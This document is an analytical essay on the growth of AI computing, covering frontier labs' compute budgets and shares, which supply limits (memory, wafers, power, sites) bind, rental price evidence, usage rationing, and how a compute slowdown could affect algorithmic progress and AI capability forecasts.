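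One year of fast growth hardly changes the long-term result. If OpenAI's compute triples by mid-2026 and the lead-time rule applies from then on, the trillion-dollar date comes only about half a year sooner. If spending kept tripling every year, the date would be early 2029.

Construction times have been close to Epoch AI's estimates. The essay listed Meta's Hyperion as a project for late 2029 or 2030, but its first phase is now due about three years after construction started. The Abilene campus took a little over two years to reach about a gigawatt.

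The labs grew faster than these times suggest because they rented sites that other companies had already built or begun. On Epoch AI's ladder, renting is an option only up to about $30 million. But in 2026 Anthropic avoided the wait for a new data centre by agreeing to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of its Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

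Investors were also less cautious than Epoch AI had expected. The essay argued that uncertain returns would prevent a "YOLO scaleup", meaning betting everything at once. OpenAI then raised $122 billion in early 2026, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described its spending as "YOLOing", according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. Investors could judge the returns before a new site opened, because revenue from the existing chips was rising every month.

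OpenAI's plans imply slower growth after 2026. According to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), the company was aiming in February to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, and a July presentation to investors gave $856 billion. If both totals cover 2026 to 2030 and spending is $50 billion in 2026, it grows about 1.45-fold a year under the February plan and 1.65-fold under the July one, reaching $220 billion to $370 billion in 2030.

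The forecast for 2027 also points to a slowdown. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion that year, and to spend $40 billion more than it takes in, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Even if revenue triples as planned, total spending would grow 1.8-fold, from $80 billion in 2026 to about $145 billion.

The experience of 2026 therefore pushes back the slowdown that the lead-time argument predicts more than it refutes the argument. Epoch AI was wrong about how soon investors would hesitate, but the labs avoided the long lead times by using capacity that others had started building earlier, and that capacity is limited.

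### How much compute the labs use

The labs use much less of the world's compute than their prominence suggests. Epoch AI estimates the following for the end of 2025, counting chips used for research, training and inference. The last column assumes that 16 million H100e were in operation worldwide.

| Developer | H100e used | 90% range | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
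| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the estimated 16 million running. That total is uncertain because it assumes that chips start work one quarter after they are sold. If they take two quarters, only 12 million were running and the five labs already used about half.

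Ownership is more concentrated, with the five hyperscalers holding 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But they rent much of it out and use a lot for other purposes. Meta, for instance, also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the rest goes to smaller developers, open models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

### When the labs run out of headroom

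Josh You, who wrote the analysis of frontier labs' compute for Epoch AI, worked out how long the leading labs can keep outgrowing the industry. He supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year, while the world's stock triples:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The two labs' share of the world's stock would be 27% after one year, 47% after three and 84% after five. It would pass 80% after 4.8 years and reach 100% after 5.6. These dates are probably too late, because growth in the world's stock has since slowed to 2.6-fold a year. At that rate the two labs would have 80% after 3.2 years and 100% after 3.7, which is around the start of 2030 if counted from May 2026.

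Dylan Patel expects it to happen even sooner. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he estimated that the two labs are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50% in 2027. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. If the labs have about 12 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and take 45% of the 2027 additions, they will end 2027 with about 35, roughly triple what they started the year with. To triple again in 2028, they would need another 70 gigawatts, all that Patel expects the world to add that year.

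Before then, the limit would raise the prices labs pay. Patel puts the usual cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. Even a company that runs free open models can earn more than that, so it won't give up its chips cheaply. He thinks the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70% or more of the new supply in 2028. At $12.5 million per megawatt, $50 billion rents four gigawatts for a year, but at $25 million it rents only two. Patel says SpaceX has already charged $25 million or more.

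Once the labs have most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the total. Chips give about 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year, so quadrupling the compute added would require spending to grow about threefold:

4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1

Josh You says capital spending would have to more than double every year. He starts from about $1 trillion, almost 1% of the world's yearly output. Tripling that twice gives more than $9 trillion, or close to 9% of today's output. He thinks such growth is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

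He also stresses that there is no reason to expect growth to halt abruptly in 2029. If capex stayed flat after a year in which the world's stock of computing grew 2.6-fold, better chips would still make each year's addition 30% larger than the last. The stock would grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, and annual growth would slowly approach 1.3-fold.

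*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay posted on an online forum, reaches a similar conclusion about training runs. It argues that without a transformative commercial success by about 2029, training compute will grow three to four times more slowly, and that progress that took six years would take 20 to 25. If the largest runs now grow fivefold a year, they would then grow 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year.

### Smaller gains from more compute

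The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for a different reason, though his forecast is about AI progress rather than the number of chips. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he argues that each improvement in AI requires a much larger increase in compute than the last. He expects extra compute to contribute about half as much to progress as it has since 2020.

Developers are running short of high-quality text for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They have turned to reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. Ord thinks they can still increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it equals pre-training compute, and perhaps another tenfold after that. In February 2026 he therefore expected little slowing during the year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

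Investors fund compute, and therefore chip orders, in the hope of better products. OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and revenue both triple each year, and it claims that stronger models bring in the money for more compute. Ord doubts that compute drives revenue so directly. A model's prediction error falls roughly with compute to the power of −0.05, so halving the error takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. Given such slow improvement, it would be a strange coincidence if revenue rose exactly in step with compute. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. If so, the labs' compute can outgrow their sales only while investors cover the difference.

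*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* replies that better algorithms make the same chips about three times as effective each year, and that better hardware adds another factor of 1.4. Together these give a tenfold improvement every 1.6 years, even if AI investment stays at a constant share of GDP. This is a good objection to Ord's forecast for AI progress, but not to the claim that spending may level off.

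### What could keep growth fast

Companies can shorten some lead times by applying for permits before they have the money and by opening a large site one building at a time, so that the first chips earn revenue while construction continues. Fabs are harder to speed up. Patel says in the same Dwarkesh Podcast interview that news of higher demand takes a long time to reach the far end of the supply chain. Carl Zeiss has only recently accepted that it must supply enough mirrors for 100 EUV machines a year.

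A government could also pay for a huge project without waiting for revenue, as the United States did for the atomic bomb. That would remove the pauses between steps. But construction would speed up only as much as extra spending allows, and Epoch AI notes that there is little evidence on how much time such spending saves.

Automation might help more. Robots could build data centres faster, and AI systems could design them better. Epoch AI calls this very speculative and doesn't expect it to prevent a slowdown. Automation would also have to come early, because a fab must be under way by about 2027 to produce chips in 2030.

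The most important reply is that revenue may grow fast enough to justify larger steps. Brockman said in June that only 10 to 20 million people used AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, while ChatGPT had about a billion users. If most of those users adopted agents, demand would far exceed the available compute.

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, estimated that about $6 billion invested in fabs yields chips for one gigawatt every year. Over five years, the first year's chips work for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years. At $100 billion of revenue per gigawatt-year, the chips would bring in $1.5 trillion. He asked why nobody would pay for more mirrors with returns like that.

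His calculation leaves out most of the costs. If each gigawatt earns roughly $25 billion, as Anthropic's does across its whole fleet, the revenue is about $375 billion, and the five gigawatts of sites cost $250 billion. That is still a good return, but investors could reasonably want to see it before they pay for the next step. Dylan Patel doubts that the labs will pay suppliers like Zeiss to expand in the next two years. He expects the labs to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, when the industry's capex will be about $2 trillion.

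There are early signs that investors have become choosier. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter, compared with $567 million at Anthropic, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion and had found about $15 billion by early December, according to *Tahminin yüzde 80 üzerinde* (2026), an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. It puts OpenAI's cash reserves at more than $100 billion, so the company can pay for its next step even if this round falls short.

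## How to tell which limit binds now

When an input is the binding limit, its price rises, or buyers wait longer for it if sellers keep the price down. Other inputs sit idle because there is too little of it.

Economists call the value of one more unit of an input its shadow price. The hypothetical industry described earlier had enough memory for 60,000 accelerators and enough site power for 70,000. Suppose each accelerator uses eight memory stacks and earns its owner $16,000 after all costs. One more stack is then worth $2,000 on top of its market price, and one more megawatt is worth nothing. Once there is enough memory to use all the power, another stack adds nothing, while the 1.5 kilowatts that one accelerator needs are worth $16,000, or about $10,700 per kilowatt.

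Market prices reflect shadow prices, the value of one more unit of a scarce input, only if sellers raise prices when supply is short. Memory makers have raised their prices steeply, while TSMC mostly keeps its prices stable and makes customers wait. Prices alone would therefore reveal the memory shortage but not the wafer shortage.

Black-market prices are one measure of the chip shortage in China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300s, which costs about $600,000 elsewhere, sold for $2.8 million there in October 2026. If that price is typical, one more legal rack would be worth about $2.2 million more to a Chinese buyer than it costs.

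### Missing chips in 2023, missing buildings in 2025

In 2023, chips seemed to be the binding limit. TSMC was short of packaging capacity, and the chip shortage let server makers sharply raise their prices and margins, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Buildings were easier to find, and as late as 2024 xAI could still move its chips into an idle factory.

By late 2025 Microsoft was short of power rather than chips. On the BG2 podcast, the host asked its chief executive, Satya Nadella, about Jensen Huang's claim that there would be no surplus of compute for two or three years. Nadella replied that his biggest problem was power, and that without it "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" (Techzine, *Satya Nadella*). Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that he lacked "warm shells", or finished buildings with electricity.

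Idle chips are good evidence that something else is in short supply, because they lose value every month and a company gains little by admitting to them. But Nadella didn't say how many chips were idle. Many investors also doubted at the time that AI spending would pay off, and a company would rather blame unused chips on a lack of power than on a lack of customers.

Rents suggest that the shortage of powered buildings was more Microsoft's problem than the whole industry's. A rented chip comes with its building and electricity, so a general shortage should have made renting expensive. Yet SemiAnalysis found that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025. Older chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, so the low rent doesn't prove that compute was plentiful.

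### What rents showed in 2026

Rents then rose quickly. Epoch AI estimated that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% by May 2026. SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

Estimates of the rise in chip rental prices vary widely because they cover different parts of the market. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about contracts. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz tracks spot rents, the prices for chips rented at short notice. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an index published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* collects advertised prices.

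| What was measured | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contracts | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 an hour | SemiAnalysis |
| B200, spot | six weeks from early March 2026 | $2.31 to $4.95 | Tunguz |
| H100, rental index | January to October 2026 | +35% | Asianet Newsable |
| H200, rental index | January to October 2026 | +160% | Asianet Newsable |
| Chips released since 2024, advertised | October 2024 to November 2026 | $2.12 to $5.45 | Sarı |
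| Chips from 2020 to 2023, advertised | October 2024 to November 2026 | $1.35 to $1.60 | Sarı |
| Older chips, advertised | October 2024 to November 2026 | $1.77 to $1.06 | Sarı |

Advertised prices are the least reliable. A cloud company usually fixes its short-notice price for months and lets the share of its chips that are rented vary, so the price changes only after demand has. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

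Sources can disagree even on whether rents are rising or falling. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the same index as Asianet Newsable's, says that H100 rents fell about 23% below their January level in the first quarter. SemiAnalysis saw prices for one-year contracts rise in those months. Contract prices are the better guide because contracts account for most rentals by value, but SemiAnalysis helps AI labs find chips to rent, so it has an interest in a busy market.

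High rental prices for AI chips don't show which input is scarce, but events in early 2026 point to memory. SemiAnalysis reports that when memory prices jumped in January, server makers raised the price of AI servers by more than the memory had cost them. Some cloud companies then delayed or dropped plans to install more servers, which left fewer chips to rent. Memory was therefore at least part of the cause of the high rental prices.

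Token prices are a poor guide to chip scarcity. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that token prices had fallen almost 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). She also said that customers were renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips at up to twice the original rate. Token prices can fall while rents rise if each chip produces more tokens. If a company's rent rises 30% and token prices fall 60%, it keeps the same margin by producing about 3.3 times as many tokens per chip-hour (1.3 ÷ 0.4). Better software and smaller models can make this possible.

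### Rationing at the labs

Labs that don't want to raise prices can limit use instead. In late March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude complained that they were reaching a five-hour usage limit within 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic had made usage count faster toward the limit at peak times and stopped some outside tools from drawing on its subscriptions. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reports that OpenAI set new daily limits for some subscribers and dropped its video model Sora, partly to free up compute. Google had limited free access to Gemini 3 in November 2025.

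Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, told Scientific American that the labs prefer usage limits to higher prices because limits give everyone some access. But he added that flat-rate subscriptions need limits anyway. Someone who uses a model ten times as much costs the lab about ten times as much but pays the same $20 a month. So a usage limit is a sign of shortage only if the lab suddenly tightens it, as Anthropic did.

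Anthropic also partly caused its own shortage. When it capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. Labs have to order compute long before they know how many customers they will have, and Dario Amodei had bought cautiously because too large an order could bankrupt the company. Anthropic's revenue then grew faster than he had planned for. The size of its earlier orders limited its service that spring, and more money could not have changed that within a few weeks.

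### How many tokens the world's chips could produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to measure how close the whole industry is to running out of compute, which complaints about limits can't show. It estimated how many tokens the world's chips could generate, assuming that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's compute, served only Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion weights. Each user had to receive at least 35 tokens a second.

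The researchers first calculated how long a rack of 72 GB200s needs to serve B users at once if each sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The chips can calculate and move data at the same time, so the total is whichever of these takes longer:

arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The rack spends nearly all of the 869 milliseconds reading the model's 500 GB of weights a thousand times, once for each token of the answer. Up to about 869 users, memory speed is the limit, and the rack can take on more users with little slowdown. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and extra users slow everyone down. For prompts of 25,000 tokens, the limit switches from memory speed to arithmetic at about 130 users.

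The estimate also assumes that a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, a common shortcut that raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Real racks are slower than the formulas imply. Epoch AI adjusted three numbers in its predictions to fit 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a version with apparently the same architecture. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the estimate for one GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The benchmarks used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the correction may be wrong for full racks.

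| Length of prompt | Output tokens per second, all GB200s and GB300s |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

For comparison, Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second. That count very likely includes prompts. If there are eight prompt tokens for each output token, it comes to about 130 million output tokens a second. Epoch AI also estimated that if the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could easily supply that for short prompts, but for the longest prompts they might supply only an eighth of the tokens needed.

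Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. Demand seems to grow faster, since the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, has been rising about tenfold a year. If both rates held, demand that started at a tenth of supply would catch up in about two years:

ln(10) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 2.1 years

Demand growth is the weakest part of this comparison. Token counts don't show which models produced the tokens, and much of the tenfold growth may come from small models that need far less compute than Kimi K2.6. Falling prices also encourage people to use more. The supply figure leaves out 60% of the world's compute, but it also counts chips that weren't running yet and assumes none are used for research, which takes most of the labs' compute. The 3.4-fold growth may also be too high for short prompts, which are limited by arithmetic, because the world's stock of compute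 grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

Epoch AI's estimate makes a shortage of computing for long tasks plausible, and the rise in rents supports it. But the rise doesn't show what is causing the shortage, because a lack of wafers, memory or buildings would reduce the number of running chips in each case.

### Chips sold and chips running

The delay between selling a chip and switching it on is a better measure of how scarce sites are. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running if the delay was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two.

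A large gap doesn't by itself mean that buildings are late. When the stock triples every year, a constant delay of one quarter leaves 24% of all the chips ever sold idle, and a delay of two quarters leaves 42%:

1 − 3^(−1/4) ≈ 0.24

1 − 3^(−1/2) ≈ 0.42

Some delay is normal. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, before the cloud company has them. If a delay of one quarter is normal, only the second quarter of delay would come from waiting for sites. In that case, at most about 4 million H100e were in storage for lack of a building at the end of 2025. Those chips would have needed about 4.4 gigawatts at the same power per H100e as OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI assumed the two delays and didn't measure them, so the true number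 could be much smaller.

The delay seems to have shortened since. Nvidia says hyperscalers brought its new Rubin systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as the previous generation (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Early Blackwell racks leaked and overheated, so part of the gain comes from better hardware. Customers may also postpone delivery until a building is ready, in which case this figure doesn't include the wait.

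In November Kress said Nvidia's chips at the cloud companies were all fully in use, according to ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. Nadella's account a year earlier was very different. But Kress was probably talking about installed chips, and Microsoft was still receiving data centre capacity late in the third quarter.

### Different buyers, different shortages

On the same call, Kress named almost every limit. She said demand still exceeded supply and Nvidia was trying to get more wafers, packaging and substrates (the boards under the chips), according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. She also called land, power and buildings critical, and said many cloud start-ups and AI labs were growing faster than their finances could support. Nvidia's shareholders like to hear that demand exceeds supply, and the problems with sites and finance belong to its customers.

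Nvidia's spending is better evidence than its statements. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and the latest increase was mostly for memory. Nvidia would regret those contracts if memory soon became plentiful. Observer's *Nvidia's Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including up to $105 billion for one Ohio campus where OpenAI plans to rent space. The two sums aren't comparable because Nvidia expects to pay for the memory but pays on a guarantee only if someone defaults. Still, Nvidia evidently believes its sales depend on both parts and sites. When two inputs are almost equally scarce, adding only one helps little, so it makes sense to pay for both.

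In late 2026, shortages of memory and other chip parts seem to limit the industry as a whole more than a lack of sites does. For some companies, the limit is borrowing costs. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15% in October, as Michael Parekh noted in his newsletter, while investors lent to Anthropic's chip project at 8.5% even without a guarantee. CoreWeave could probably find customers for more chips, but many new sites would be unprofitable if it had to borrow at 15%.

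Which limit binds also depends on the region. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to customers from outside China. One company in Singapore told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough such customers outside the United States. Data centres in Southeast Asia may therefore soon have to cut back, while the Chinese labs that rent chips from them may not get enough.

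Executives who name different shortages may also be thinking of different periods. Over a few weeks the number of running chips is fixed, and a lab can only ration its share or outbid others for more. Over a year it can install more chips if it finds memory and a building. Over three or four years new fabs and power stations can open, and the limit becomes the money to build them. Nadella was talking about chips Microsoft already owned, while TSMC's executives meant chips that customers wanted in future years.

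When one shortage eases, growing demand soon meets another. Heim describes how a lab that gets its chips must then find power, so it turns to gas turbine makers whose sales had been flat for a decade. The same could happen when new memory factories open in 2027 and 2028. Memory should then get cheaper and Nvidia could ship more accelerators, but each would need about four kilowatts of site power capacity, which someone must have started building years earlier.

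## What slower growth in computing would do to AI progress

If the growth of computing slows, AI progress won't necessarily slow by the same amount, because developers also find ways to get better models out of the same chips. Some researchers treat these improvements as a separate source of progress that would continue with little new hardware. Others think they come mostly from experiments, which need a lot of compute.

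### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If a new training method reaches the same test scores with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Most estimates include better training data as well as better algorithms. Effective compute combines hardware and software:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

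Suppose physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. If hardware growth then falls to twofold a year, effective compute grows sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiples, the new growth rate is 72% of the old one:

ln 6 ÷ ln 12 = 1.79 ÷ 2.48 ≈ 0.72

On a logarithmic scale, hardware growth has halved, but growth in effective compute has fallen by only 28%. A thousandfold increase in effective compute would take 3.9 years instead of 2.8.

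The loss is larger if better algorithms depend on compute. In the extreme case, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of efficiency, from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold (√3). Effective compute then grows 3.5-fold a year, and the thousandfold increase takes 5.6 years.

### How fast algorithms improve

The standard estimate, from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Most newer estimates are higher.

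Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. A model scores 50% on a test when its ability equals the test's difficulty. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports their estimate that efficiency grows about sixfold a year.

MIRI, a nonprofit research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell. For each level, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median decline across levels is 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to some levels, based on the author's judgement, is 60-fold.

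Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published estimates with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

| Source | Best estimate, per year | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper led by Ho, pre-training only | 3× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6× | not given |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, expected for the following year | 20× | 2× to 200× |

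The ranges are wide partly because labs seldom publish how much compute they used. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. The 2024 paper assumed that every lab had equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI, correcting this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as one-ninth of the original figure.

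A single pair of models implies a smaller gain, of 2- to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores much better on a general knowledge test.

These differences matter less for a slowdown than one might expect. The next table shows the logarithmic growth that would be lost if hardware growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Loss if algorithms don't depend on compute | Loss if they depend on it entirely |
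|---|---|---|
| 2× | 33% | 50% |
| 3× | 28% | 50% |
| 10× | 19% | 50% |
| 20× | 16% | 50% |

With a gain of 10-fold or more, slower growth in computing would be a minor problem for AI if algorithms didn't depend on computing, but a serious one if they did.

### Whether better algorithms need more chips

Some inventions provide most of their benefit only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raised its advantage about 2.6-fold. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would be more than 20,000-fold.

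Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may thus be the growing benefit of a few old ones, which would level off if training runs stopped growing. A lab limited to small runs might also miss the next idea whose benefit grows with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. But the Transformer result is less certain than it looks, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the last five orders of magnitude are extrapolated.

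The main counterargument is that most recent gains may have come from data. Developers now filter their training text, pay experts to write more of it, and use stronger models to teach weaker ones. DistilBERT, an early model taught this way, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the compute. Paying experts requires only money, but generating text with a model also requires chips.

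Epoch AI also points out that models improved over a recent year in which training runs hardly grew. Progress therefore doesn't depend only on larger runs, but it may still depend on compute, because labs use much of their compute for experiments and their total compute has kept rising. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

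### A forecast with less compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate when AI would reach given levels of capability if growth in computing slowed. They measured progress by time horizon, as defined by the research organisation METR. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

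Their model has two parts. Time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experimental compute. If ideas also get harder to find as algorithms improve, the growth of efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth of experimental compute. Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates in the past, from which the authors derive a simple rule:

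future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. Adding human researchers to the model reduces this loss only slightly, from 50% to about 45%.

The paper estimates OpenAI's past compute from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and its future compute from the company's spending projections, as reported in September 2025. In those projections, growth slows from about 2028.

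| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Slower growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 on the old trend arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late.

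Under OpenAI's plans from 2026, spending grows 1.45- to 1.65-fold a year until 2030. With chips improving 1.3-fold a year, compute would grow 1.9- to 2.1-fold. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. If that pattern held, the horizon would double every 11 to 13 months.

They tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of several sizes built with the same algorithms. Using ten times as much training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8, and a single slope fitted both families well. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If that reflects diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

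This test doesn't check the most important assumption, that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute grows. Compute, algorithms and time horizons all rose steadily over the same years, so we can't tell from the historical record whether algorithms would have improved without the growth in compute. The seven-month trend may also be out of date. The frontier trend that Ho and colleagues found in test scores corresponds to a doubling about every five months.

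### Whether researchers can replace chips

A lab short of compute could hire more people, or use AI systems as researchers, to design better experiments and run fewer of them. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, adding researchers, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however many researchers the lab adds.

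In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity from how much more compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 yearly observations in total, from 2014 to 2024.

The first model measures research compute in FLOP and estimates an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58. At that value, when wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute, labs use about 28% more compute per employee. This result implies that researchers can replace a lot of hardware.

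Their second model counts how many experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models. These experiments become more expensive as the models grow, even though each FLOP gets cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

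The data are not enough to tell which model is right. The authors had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption fixes in advance the number of large experiments, which is the quantity the second model is meant to study. The ratio is also doubtful. One check in Whitfill's later paper with Snodin and Becker assumes that training takes only a tenth of the combined total, which would make research compute nine times as large as training compute.

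Whether a software-only intelligence explosion is possible depends on whether labour can replace compute. In this scenario, AI systems improve the algorithms they run on, which lets more or smarter AI researchers run on the same chips. If labour can replace compute, the process might speed up even with no new hardware. If it can't, Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider implausible.

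Human labour could be the scarce input instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research a lab could do with unlimited effective compute, when AI can perform a share α of the tasks and people must do the rest:

maximum research = human labour ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

The formula holds when σ, the elasticity between tasks, is below 1. At σ = 0.5, a lab that can automate half its tasks can do at most four times as much research as its human staff could alone, and a lab that can automate 90% can do at most 100 times as much. A lab close to its maximum would lose little from a compute shortage.

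### Getting more from each chip

Companies also respond to scarcity by changing what they build and how they use it. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its peak computing speed grew 2.6-fold.

The larger figure comes from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when agents work on long tasks. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. The score therefore depends on memory size, memory speed, links between chips and support for short number formats, as well as on arithmetic speed. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, an Nvidia GB300 counts as eight H200s, though its peak speed is only about 2.5 times as high. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, made up half of the world's peak compute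 but 73% of its capacity for agents.

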